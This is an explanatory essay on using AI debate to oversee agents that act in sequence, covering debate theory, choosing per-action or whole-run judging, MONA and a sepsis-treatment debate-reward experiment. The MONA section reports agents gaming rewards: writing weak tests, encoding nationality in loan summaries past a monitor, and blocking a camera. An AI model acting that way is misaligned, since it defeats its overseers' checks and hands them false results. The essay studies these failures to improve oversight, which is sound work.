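# Debate as oversight for agents that act in sequence, and for debates that are repeated

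## How debate works, and what changes when actions or debates follow one another

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue before a judge, who is either a human or a model trained to imitate one. The judge decides which debater did better, and developers can use the verdict to train the debaters or to check a particular output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method and worked it out for single questions. Using debate to supervise AI agents adds two complications. The judge may have to assess one action in a long series, in which each action depends on the ones before it. The same debaters may also meet many times, with information from earlier debates available.

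Debate is needed because AI systems can produce work that people cannot assess. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and a system can learn them by imitation. There are other tasks she cannot do herself but can still judge; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. In the hard cases, she sees the answer and hears the explanation but still cannot tell whether the answer is right, because the flaw is too subtle for her. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) gives the example of the Go program AlphaGo. Some of its moves looked strange or plainly wrong to human experts, so training it on expert approval of each move would have failed. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight.

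### The debate game

In its simplest form the game of 2018 has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater wins.
5. Each debater maximises its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum: one debater's gain is exactly the other's loss.

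The judge also needs an instruction, for example to reward whichever debater said the most useful true thing. Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of objections and replies through a very large tree of possible arguments, without hearing a full comparison of beaches, prices and temperatures. She can still draw a conclusion about the whole tree because each debater had an incentive to choose the line that most damaged the other's case. If a debater abandons a losing answer and switches to another, such as Hawaii, that counts as conceding.

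Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory to study how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can decide the questions q in the class P. If an AI system supplies a supporting statement x and H only has to check it, H can decide the questions in NP, which have the form "there is an x such that H accepts (q, x)". If an opponent may then answer with any y, the form becomes "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts (q, x, y)", which is one level higher again. When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The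 proof assumes a judge who makes no errors and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) restates the result and argues that any study of scalable oversight should put learning at its centre. A debate that would certify the right answer under optimal play is of little use if training never produces debaters who play that way.

With human judges, debate depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies should expect to lose, and honesty is the best strategy. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six random pixels of an image, it named the right digit 59.4% of the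 time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, and on 74.4% without that rule.

Later tests with language had more mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology before and after reading a debate between two copies of a strong language model. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas a single model arguing for one answer brought no gain. The debate did correct mistaken beliefs, though guessing would already give 50%. When weaker language models were the judges, one improved from about 85% to 90% and another dropped from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Whether the central claim holds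 therefore seems to depend on the particular judge and debaters, and a designer has to test it for the pairing they use.

### Equilibrium and value

Two terms from game theory, equilibrium and value, help describe "optimal play". A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The value of a zero-sum game is the expected payoff that the first player can guarantee and that the second player can prevent the first from exceeding. Kovařík and Carey note that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game yields this same payoff, so we can speak of *the* value.

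A small invented example illustrates both terms. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and each debater has only two strategies, arguing honestly or lying. Suppose an honest debater beats a liar in 80% of debates, for an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and two debaters with the same strategy win equally often. Alice's expected payoffs are shown below, and Bob's are the same numbers with the opposite sign.

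| | Bob argues honestly | Bob lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice argues honestly** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Alice lies** | −0.6 | 0 |

In equilibrium, both argue honestly. If either switched to lying while the other stayed honest, the liar's payoff would fall from 0 to −0.6. The game's value is 0, because Alice can guarantee herself at least 0 by arguing honestly, and Bob can keep her from getting more by doing the same.

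If the judge instead prefers the liar in 80% of debates, the two figures of 0.6 change sign, both debaters lie at equilibrium, and the value is still 0. A designer therefore cannot tell whether debaters will be honest from the value or from the fact that the game is zero-sum. Kovařík and Carey measure truth separately, by the distance between the winning answer and the correct one under optimal play. In a simplified model where each argument reveals one feature of the world, they prove that optimal play gives the correct answer whenever that answer depends on no more features than each debater has turns, because either debater can then reveal all the relevant features whatever the opponent does. The guarantee no longer holds if each debater has fewer turns than there are relevant features.

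### Debate in training and debate at the time of use

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model debates copies of itself, and the verdicts serve as reward. Training takes more debates than people could judge, so a second model learns to predict human verdicts and judges most of the debates. After training, the system can stop at step 2 and give its answer without a debate.

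In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) carried out training of this kind at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. One model learned to play both a generator, which solves the problem, and a critic, which attacks the solution, while a smaller model with fixed parameters judged. In a comparison run without a critic, the generator soon learned to win the judge's approval for wrong answers. With the critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the generator's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it. The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote ever longer attacks and won almost every time, whether it was right or wrong.

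A developer can also hold a debate about an output just before relying on it. The developer then uses the verdict to decide whether to accept the output, and doesn't use it for training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well a weaker model labels solutions to coding and logic problems as right or wrong after a debate, with no training involved. The critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge checked its objections instead of only summarising them.

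When debate is used in training, one wrong verdict among many thousands shifts the model slightly, and later verdicts can correct the shift. When debate is used to check outputs at the time of use, a wrong verdict lets a bad output through or blocks a good one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that there is no documented case of a frontier laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production, so neither use seems to be routine yet.

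### Actions in sequence

In all of these experiments, the judge evaluates one answer at a time, whereas agents act in sequence. OpenAI estimates that the share of research assignments its agents finished without human intervention, among those that would take a person four to eight hours, rose from 13% to 35% between March and October 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

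In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to move its billing software to a new database library. The agent takes 200 actions, which include reading files, editing them and running tests, and it chooses each action based on what it has just found. At action 12, it changes how the software stores amounts of money, from whole cents to decimal fractions that the computer can store only approximately. The edit is tidy and all tests pass. At action 150, the totals on some invoices are off by a cent, and the agent has by then taken 138 more actions that depend on the change.

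The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, take as the basis for most present-day agents. At each step the environment is in some *state*: here the files, the test results and the installed software. The acting agent, the system under oversight, chooses an *action*, and the state and the action together determine how likely each next state is. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. A *run* is the complete series of states and actions from the start of the task to its end. Rewards arrive along the way, and the *return* from step t adds up the rewards from there on,

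G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

where r_t is the reward that follows action t. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied once more.

The choice of γ matters a good deal in a run this long. Suppose the only reward is 1, paid after action 200 if the billing software works. With γ = 0.99, the return from action 12 is 0.99 to the power of 188, or about 0.15. With γ = 0.9, it is about 2.5 billionths, so action 12's effect on the end result would have practically no influence on training.

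Everitt and colleagues class debate as a question-answering system, a type they consider safer because it does not act on the world directly or plan far ahead. Using debate to oversee the coding agent gives up that advantage. It also makes the judge's job harder, because human supervision scales badly when an agent acts faster than a person can review its work, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes.

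### Two remarks from 2018

Irving and colleagues foresaw both complications. They described each in a few lines, in a list of extensions to the simple game, and left the details to future work.

The section "Environment interaction" covers systems that act in the world, such as one that operates a robot. The desired output is then a sequence of actions, and the system can compute each action only after it has taken the previous one. This requires "one debate per action", according to the section, but at test time the system can again stop once it has computed the actions. The billing software would therefore need 200 debates, and many judgements, for every training run, but no debates after deployment.

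The remark leaves open which question the judge should answer in each of these per-action debates. She could decide whether action 12 is a sound edit to the code as it stands, in which case the agent would probably win. She could instead decide whether the run will end well if the agent makes the edit. The company cares about that second question, but the answer depends on the 188 actions still to come and on the policy that will choose them. The remark also leaves open whether a debater's reward for action 12 should come only from the verdict on that action or also from verdicts later in the run.

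The other remark, "Long term state", concerns carried information, meaning anything from earlier debates that a participant can use in a later one, such as transcripts, verdicts or reputations. Irving and colleagues write that each debate is an independent game, but that agents could use information from past debates to make better decisions. They argue that this "does not change optimal play" because the games are zero sum, so any equilibrium of the iterated game "is weakly dominated by a strategy which treats each game as separate". One strategy weakly dominates another if it never does worse and sometimes does better, so on this view a debater loses nothing by ignoring earlier debates.

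It is an open question whether a real series of debates meets the conditions of that argument. We can test this with the theory of repeated games, in which players play the same game many times and can base their choices on earlier rounds. The argument concerns optimal play, which trained debaters only approximate, and it covers what the debaters carry over between debates but not what the judge carries over. The debates about the billing software raise a further difficulty because they are not independent. If the agent carries out whichever edit wins the debate at action 12, that debate determines which code the debaters argue about at action 13. Game theorists call a series in which play in one game affects the next a stochastic game. In such a series, a debater may have reason to give up a little now for a better position later, even though each debate is zero-sum.

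## Choosing what each debate judges: an action, a plan or a whole run

To use debate on its billing agent, the company has to decide what each debate is about. Irving and colleagues assumed one debate per action. The company could instead hold a single debate, either about the agent's plan before work begins or about the finished run.

### Three units compared

| | Each action | The plan | The finished run |
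|---|---|---|---|
| Debates for a run of 200 actions | 200 | 1 | 1 |
| What the judge must know | The code as it stands at that action, and perhaps what will follow | The task, the old software and the likely surprises | The record of all 200 actions |
| When she can still stop the error at action 12 | Just before the edit | Before any work, if the plan mentions how to store amounts of money | Only before the company releases the software |
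| How credit reaches a single action | Directly, from its own verdict | Only as far as the action follows the plan | Through one verdict that all 200 actions share |

Judging each action separately gives the finest control but requires the most debates. Training over 1,000 runs would take 200,000 debates, and the code would be slightly different in each one.

Debating the plan takes little work and happens before the agent acts, but the plan may leave out the decision that matters. For example, the agent might not think about how to store amounts of money until it opens the relevant file. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that plans made before execution routinely violate constraints that surface only once execution starts. The agent may also stop following the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes this failure from following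 a plan that never suited the task. Of these two failures, a debate held in advance can catch only the unsuitable plan.

Planning ahead works for some tasks. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compared agents that planned the whole task at once with agents that planned one step at a time, on questions that required several database or search calls. Step-by-step planning was not consistently more accurate, and it used far more tokens. The tasks were well defined, however, and according to the paper, step-by-step planning may be better in uncertain environments, such as an old billing system.

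The debaters could also argue about the conditions that any plan must meet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a "task contract" that records the desired outcome, the limits and the evidence required. It is fixed at the start, so the plan can change while the criteria for accepting the work stay the same. If the task contract for the billing work said that old and new invoice totals must match to the cent, a judge could apply that rule at action 12 or at the end.

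A finished run is hard to judge because its record is long. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, points out that whether a run is acceptable can depend on its path over hundreds of steps, whereas the usual checks look only at the final state. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), AI judges could go back to earlier screenshots and actions but were still not reliable. A judge may see that the requested output exists and overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable. Debate could plausibly help, because an opponent who wants to win has a reason to point to that action. Irving and colleagues already allow debaters to reveal small parts of an answer that is too long for the judge to read.

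The judge of a finished run also needs to know which criteria to apply. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts labelled web agents' runs separately for success, unnecessary actions that could have side effects, and loops without progress. A single win-or-lose verdict would not distinguish between them.

Credit is also harder to assign. If the verdict is the only reward and γ is 1, every action in the run has the same return. A harmless file read at action 30 then receives the same penalty as the edit at action 12, and training can separate the two only by averaging over many runs. A more direct method is to find what *ASCon* (2026) calls the earliest decisive error, the first step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Later protocols use debate to find this step.

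Still, some kinds of harm are visible only in the whole run. *The Troy Moment* (2026) warns that harmful behaviour can emerge from a sequence of individually plausible actions, without any single decision to break a rule. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem across many tasks. When a task has many correct solutions, a misaligned system could keep choosing the ones that make a later attack easier. Even a judge of whole runs could approve each of those solutions.

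### Recorded past and unknown future

Debating a finished run also differs from debating an action because the facts are already on record. Irving and colleagues note that debate works only if debaters cannot lie about the material they reveal, and that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never shown. After the run, a debater can show the judge the edit at action 12 and the wrong invoices at action 150. In a debate held at action 12, the invoices do not exist yet, so a debater can only predict that totals will be off by a cent.

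A debater can sometimes replace part of a forecast with a fact about the present. In this case, the debater could ask the judge to run one line of code that adds 0.1 and 0.2 in the new format. The result is 0.30000000000000004, which shows that the format makes small errors. The judge still has to estimate whether those errors will reach an invoice and whether the agent will correct them first.

The record shows what happened after action 12, but a debate about blame also needs to establish what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The company can find out by restoring the code to its state before action 12 and running the agent again from there, but it cannot do this for an action such as sending invoices to customers. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* notes that final success does not reveal whether the agent followed a deliberate plan or reached the goal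 by chance.

### What counts as a good action

Asked "Is this action good?", the judge may assess only the immediate result or everything likely to follow. In reinforcement learning, the second quantity is the action's *long-run value*,

Q^π(s, a) = E[G_t | state s, action a, policy π afterwards]

This is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and chooses all later actions by the policy π.

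Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent can choose between two edits at action 12. Switching to decimal fractions passes all tests immediately but leaves a 30% chance that the billing software works at the end. Keeping whole cents breaks six tests, which take five more actions to repair, but leaves a 90% chance. A judge of immediate results would prefer decimal fractions and a judge of long-run value would prefer whole cents, even if both have every fact right.

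The chance of success also depends on the policy π. If the agent always compares old and new invoices before it finishes, it will probably find the rounding errors, and the chance of success after the switch might be 85%. The judge therefore needs to know whose later behaviour to assume: the current agent's, the agent's after more training, or a careful human engineer's.

Judging immediate results is easier, but it can lead an agent to act badly. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) argues that agents that score each step locally make early commitments they cannot reverse, and that the resulting loss has no upper limit in the worst case. The paper also proves that in some environments every such strategy fails, while looking just one step ahead avoids the failure. So the judge's instructions should mention long-run value, even though she can only estimate it.

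### Rewarding one verdict or the sum

Rewarding action 12 only by the verdict of its own debate is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward it by the sum of all verdicts from action 12 to the end of the run.

Summing the verdicts makes sense if each one covers only its action's immediate result, because the sum then measures the whole run. If each verdict already estimates long-run value, the sum counts later results many times. Whether the software works after action 200 would affect all 200 verdicts, while the immediate result of action 1 would affect only one. Summing also gives the agent a reason to steer towards situations where its later actions are easy to defend.

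A two-step task shows the danger. An agent has to write a function that decides whether a triangle has at least two equal sides. It first writes ten correct tests, five using triangles whose first two sides are equal and five using triangles with three different sides. It then writes code that compares only the first two sides, and the code passes every test. Each step looks acceptable alone, but the function gives the wrong answer for a triangle with sides 3, 5 and 5.

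In an invented example of what the agent learns, the verdict on the tests is worth at most 0.1, and the verdict on the code equals the share of tests the code passes. When the tests are thorough, the agent's code passes 80% of them on average.

| How the judge assesses the tests | Tests written | Verdict on tests | Verdict on code | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether they are correct | Weak | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
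| Only whether they are correct | Thorough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Also whether they will expose bad code | Weak | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Also whether they will expose bad code | Thorough | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

An agent rewarded by the sum of the verdicts prefers weak tests under both judges. Even the judge with foresight cannot deter it, because weak tests gain it 0.20 at the second step and she can take away at most 0.10 at the first. An agent rewarded for each step by that step's verdict alone prefers thorough tests under the judge with foresight and has no reason to prefer weak ones under the other.

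### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied this problem in *MONA* and called it multi-step reward hacking. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that the designers would not want if they understood it. It is *multi-step* when the high return required at least two steps, none of which was sufficient alone.

Their remedy is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state the agent learns to choose the action that maximises

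r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Rewards from later steps are left out, so any foresight in training comes from the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later states or rewards in order to score better now. It still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present action.

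They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

- In the coding task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests and then code, for problems like the one about triangles. Another copy of the model scored whether the tests were valid and correct and ignored how much they covered. The test score had a tenth of the weight of the code score.
- In the loan task, the same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The data were artificial: the right decision matched nationality in 100% of cases and the applicant's cash flow in 70%. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.
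- The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a camera. The agent earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. The camera was supposed to end the task after one box, but the agent could block its view and push in both.

In the coding and loan tasks, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step was also credited to the first.

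With ordinary training, the coding agent learned to write simple tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. The researchers checked this pattern over ten training runs per method. In the loan task, the ordinary agent hid nationality in the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's tight budget favourably but called for caution about an English applicant with identical finances. The monitor penalised almost none of this, with average penalties below 0.002 on a scale of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The MONA agent's score was roughly the best possible without using nationality. On the grid, agents that optimised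 over more steps learned to block the camera, and the fully short-sighted agent did not.

These environments are small, and the two that use language models have only two steps. The coding setup was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers told the model it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The experiments are good evidence that passing later rewards back to earlier steps can cause this kind of hacking, but much weaker evidence about what would happen over 200 actions.

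In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried replacing the overseer's approval with an observed outcome. A fixed copy of the model completed the task, and the first step earned whatever reward followed. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to that copy. Debating a finished run carries a similar risk. The judge knows how the run ended, so she can spot errors that she would have missed at action 12, but if she misses the trick, her verdict rewards it. Other researchers have proposed showing overseers simulated outcomes as a remedy for sycophancy, where a system tells users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues reply that foresight, combined with better oversight of single steps, will be safer for future systems.

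In practice, an agent trained with MONA will earn less measured reward than one with ordinary training, almost by definition. It won't learn strategies that people cannot understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, a strange-looking move that an overseer would probably not have approved. In theory, a perfect overseer's approval would lead to an optimal policy, and approval based on how an expert would finish the task would lead to a policy at least as good as the expert's. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring instead.

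MONA also does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step, such as code that lists the expected answer for each test. For these, Farquhar and colleagues suggest combining MONA with scalable oversight. They do not mention debate as a candidate or cite the 2018 paper, but debate and MONA fit together well. They suggest letting the agent explain its action before the overseer approves it, and warn that this makes single-step hacking more likely. In a per-action debate, an opponent could attack that explanation, and the verdict could serve as the approval r^A.

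With this combination, the judge would have to word her question carefully. Farquhar and colleagues discuss an overseer who bases her approval on a prediction market. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high reward because of it, which would lead her to reward the trick. Debaters could mislead the judge in the same way if she asked which action will score well. She would have to ask which action will lead to a result the company wants.

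Their advice on step size also helps in choosing what each debate should judge. A step should be as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough, with a margin of safety, that the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. For the billing software, the company might group routine file reads into one debate and hold a separate debate on every edit to the payment code.

### Debate on agents' work so far

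Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 apply methods described as debate to agents' actions, plans or runs. Most are meant to make the agent perform better.

In *SWE-Debate* (2025), agents debated how to fix software bugs. The system fixed 207 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 41.4%. The best competing systems that used the same language model fixed 38.8%, or 13 fewer problems, a difference that could be due to chance.

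*No Action Without a NOD* (2026) used debate as a baseline for customer-service agents. The system generated three possible next actions, and a judge chose the one that was safest, most accurate and most compliant with company policy. The judge saw the conversation and the three options but no arguments for or against them, so the task was closer to a multiple-choice question than to debate as proposed in 2018.

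*MADRA* (2025) applies debate to planning, before agents act in a physical environment. Because agents in a group can persuade each other of the same mistake, a separate critical agent weighs the arguments by their logic and ignores how many agents support them. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025) applies debate to finished runs that failed. For each step, an agent argues that this step caused the failure, and a final judge compares the arguments.

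None of these systems trains an agent on a weaker judge's verdicts in a zero-sum debate, and no experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for tasks with many steps. Tests of debate as oversight have been limited to single answers. Elasky and colleagues chose code and logic problems because a program can check the answers. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same work, lists long tasks by agents among the harder cases that motivate the research. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) measured how much better an AI system scores with the judge when it argues for the true answer than when it argues for a false one. On 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave the true answer a larger advantage than the other methods they tried. They suggest that the same measure could rate behaviour in general,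 but they have not tested this.

Theoretical work has begun to use agents as its motivating case. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) starts from an agent that completes a whole social science research project, which even an expert would find very hard to judge directly. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* compares debate with methods that reward each step of a solution, and notes that those methods work best when every step has a checkable answer, which open-ended work often lacks. It says it is too early to rank the methods for agents in practical use. The closest thing to a direct test is *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024), in which an agent that chose treatments for sepsis learned from a mixture of the patient's outcome and a debate about each action.

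## Turning verdicts into reward: the sepsis-treatment experiment

To train an agent with per-action debates, a developer has to turn each verdict into a number and decide how much that number counts relative to the reward for doing the task well. Aleksa Sukovic and Goran Radanovic proposed one way to do this in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* and tested it on hospital records. Their acting agent recommends treatment for sepsis, an infection severe enough to damage the patient's organs.

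A clinician treating sepsis gives antibiotics and also chooses how much intravenous fluid to give and what dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The records cover 18,585 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays. Each patient's stay is a run, divided into four-hour steps. At each step, 44 numbers, including heart rate, blood pressure and age, describe the patient's state. The clinician chose one of 25 treatments at each step, each combining one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels. The average run had 13 steps and the longest had 20. Slightly more than 6% of the patients died.

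Sukovic and Radanovic first trained a baseline policy on patient outcomes alone. It received a reward of 15 if the patient survived to discharge and −15 if the patient died, plus small intermediate rewards based on changes in measures of organ failure and blood lactate. They then trained new policies on a mixture of these rewards and debate verdicts.

### One debate about one treatment

For a given patient state, the new policy proposes treatment a and the baseline policy proposes treatment b. One debater argues for each treatment. They take turns revealing features of the state, three each, without repeating any, and a random draw decides who starts. The judge sees only these six features, or 13.6% of the state. The debaters can't invent values, so they can mislead the judge only by choosing which features to reveal.

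In a hypothetical case, the new policy proposes vasopressors with little fluid, and the baseline policy proposes a lot of fluid. The first debater might reveal that the patient has already retained several litres and has low blood oxygen. The second might reveal low blood pressure, a fast heart rate and little urine, all of which could suggest that the patient needs more fluid.

The judge J gives each treatment a score based on the set E of revealed features. The payoff of the debater who argues for a is

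u = +1 if J(a, E) > J(b, E)
u = 0 if J(a, E) = J(b, E)
u = −1 if J(a, E) < J(b, E)

and the opponent's payoff is −u, so the game is zero-sum. The debate reward r^d is the value of this game multiplied by 5. Computing the exact value for every state would take too long, so the researchers let trained debaters play and used the result as an estimate.

The judge is a small neural network that learned from pairs of treatments, each with a label for the better one. Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that its preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities:

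P(a preferred to b, given E) = exp J(a, E) / (exp J(a, E) + exp J(b, E))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If a scores 1.2 and b scores 0.2, the probability that a is the preferred treatment is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the model assigns high probability to the treatments labeled as better. During training, the judge saw six randomly chosen features of each state. On new patients, again seeing six random features, it picked the better treatment 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

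The payoff discards most of the information in the scores. A lead of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of 52% and a lead of 1.8 to 86%, yet both earn +1. The researchers also tried the difference in scores as the payoff, which is still zero-sum. Compared with the original payoff, the debaters did about as well without an adversary and slightly worse against one.

### Training the debaters

Each debater is a network that receives the full state, the treatment it has to defend and a list of the features already revealed. Sukovic and Radanovic compared two ways of training it:

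- In self-play, the debater argues against a frozen copy of itself. The researchers updated the copy every 100,000 training steps and repeated this 500 times.
- In max-min training, the two sides are separate networks. The main debater trains for 4,000 steps, its opponent then trains for 100,000, and this also repeats 500 times.

The second method follows the definition of an equilibrium in a zero-sum game, where the first player looks for the strategy σ₁ that does best against the most damaging reply σ₂:

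max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂)

The opponent trains long enough to find weaknesses in the main debater's current strategy. The main debater then has to learn to choose evidence that is hard to answer, even for an opponent that has adapted to that strategy. Both methods only approximate an equilibrium.

The debaters trained on pairs from the same labelled data as the judge. These debates were independent because each state was drawn at random from the records, regardless of how earlier debates ended.

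### Mixing the two rewards

The total reward for treatment a_t in state s_t is

r_t = (1 − λ) × r^e(s_t, a_t) + λ × r^d(s_t, a_t, b_t)

where r^e is the environment reward, which comes from the patient's condition and outcome, and b_t is the baseline policy's treatment. The debate coefficient λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0 only the patient's condition counts, and with λ = 1 only the verdicts count. The agent maximises the expected sum of γ^t r_t over the run, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

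An invented example with two treatments shows the effect of λ. Treatment A has an environment reward of 10 but loses its debate, for a debate reward of −5. Treatment B has an environment reward of 9 and wins its debate, for +5. Their mixed rewards are

A: 10(1 − λ) − 5λ = 10 − 15λ
B: 9(1 − λ) + 5λ = 9 − 4λ

These are equal when 11λ = 1, so the agent's preference switches from A to B at λ = 1/11, or about 0.09.

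| λ | Mixed reward of A | Mixed reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 1/11 | 8.64 | 8.64 |
| 0.25 | 6.25 | 8 |
| 1 | −5 | 5 |

The switching point also depends on the factor of 5 that turns payoffs into debate rewards. Without this factor, the debate rewards would be −1 and +1, and the preference would switch only at λ = 1/3. If a designer reports only λ, readers therefore can't tell how heavily the verdicts count.

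Sukovic and Radanovic tested λ values of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, all of which give debate a strong influence. Changing one verdict from a loss to a win adds 10λ to the mixed reward. This makes up for an environment reward that is lower by up to 3.3 at λ = 0.25, 10 at λ = 0.5, and 30 at λ = 0.75. A difference of 30 is the whole difference between a patient's survival and death. This calculation looks at a single step and ignores discounting, but it suggests that a safe λ would be low when lives are at stake and the judge is often wrong.

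Because the agent maximises a sum, it also gets credit for a treatment when it wins later debates. This could allow the multi-step reward hacking that MONA was designed to prevent. How far verdicts add up is probably limited, because the researchers capped estimates of long-run value at 20 to keep training stable. With λ = 1, winning all 13 debates of an average run would otherwise be worth about 61 from the first step. Four or five wins reach the cap, so the agent could hardly distinguish a run with five wins ahead from one with ten.

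### Learning from records

The agent learned from stored data, without treating any patients. Each step in the data contained a state, the treatment the clinician gave, the reward and the next state. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value Q of each treatment in each state and then chooses the treatment with the highest estimate. The researchers changed only the stored rewards, by mixing in the debate reward.

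The debate reward for a stored step therefore depends on how the clinician's treatment compares with the one the baseline policy proposed. If the agent would choose a treatment that isn't in the records, it gets no verdict on that treatment and has to generalise from similar cases.

This matters more because of how the labels were made. No clinician compared pairs of treatments for the study. Sukovic and Radanovic paired the treatment the clinician had given with one of the other 24, chosen at random, and assumed that a human judge would always prefer the clinician's. The judge thus learned to recognise clinicians' choices, and the agent gets the debate reward mostly for doing what clinicians did in states where the baseline policy would have done something else. With λ = 1, this comes close to imitating the clinicians.

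The assumption made a large experiment possible without paying for human verdicts, but it treats clinicians' decisions as correct even when the patient died. It also leaves out disagreement among raters, and the researchers expect labels from several people to vary more. They warn that raters tend to judge an argument by how plausible its conclusion is, especially when short of time.

### Results for the treatment policies

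Sukovic and Radanovic estimated how each policy would have performed on patients held back from training, counting +1 for a discharge and −1 for a death. They plot the estimates without tabulating them, and conclude that the debate reward made policies much more acceptable to the judge while "hardly sacrificing any performance". Even the policy trained on verdicts alone remained competitive. They also find a trade-off between performance and the judge's approval, and in slides about the study they recommend using the debate reward in moderation.

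The appendix reports how often the new policy and the baseline policy tied before the judge. In this experiment, they tied whenever they proposed the same treatment.

| λ | Ties with the baseline policy | Different treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 36% | 64% |
| 1 | 35% | 65% |

Most of the change had happened by λ = 0.25. This fits the calculation above, since most rewards before the end of a run are small and a single verdict easily outweighs them. Some of the difference could also be due to chance variation between training runs. Where the treatments differed, the judge preferred the new policy's choice more often as λ rose.

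A high approval rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same judge supplied the training reward. The rate would also have risen if the agent had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Approval from a second judge, trained on different labels, would be more convincing.

The researchers also compared mortality with the doses patients had received. For every policy, mortality was lowest among patients whose clinicians had given about the dose the policy recommended. This correlation could arise if clinicians gave unusual doses mainly to the sickest patients.

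The performance estimates have a more basic weakness. The researchers used weighted importance sampling, which estimates the results of one policy from runs produced by another. Each recorded run receives the weight

w = product over all steps t of π(a_t | s_t) / π_c(a_t | s_t)

where the numerator is the probability that the new policy π would give the recorded treatment, and the denominator is the probability that a clinician would. The clinicians' probabilities are also an estimate, from a network trained to imitate them.

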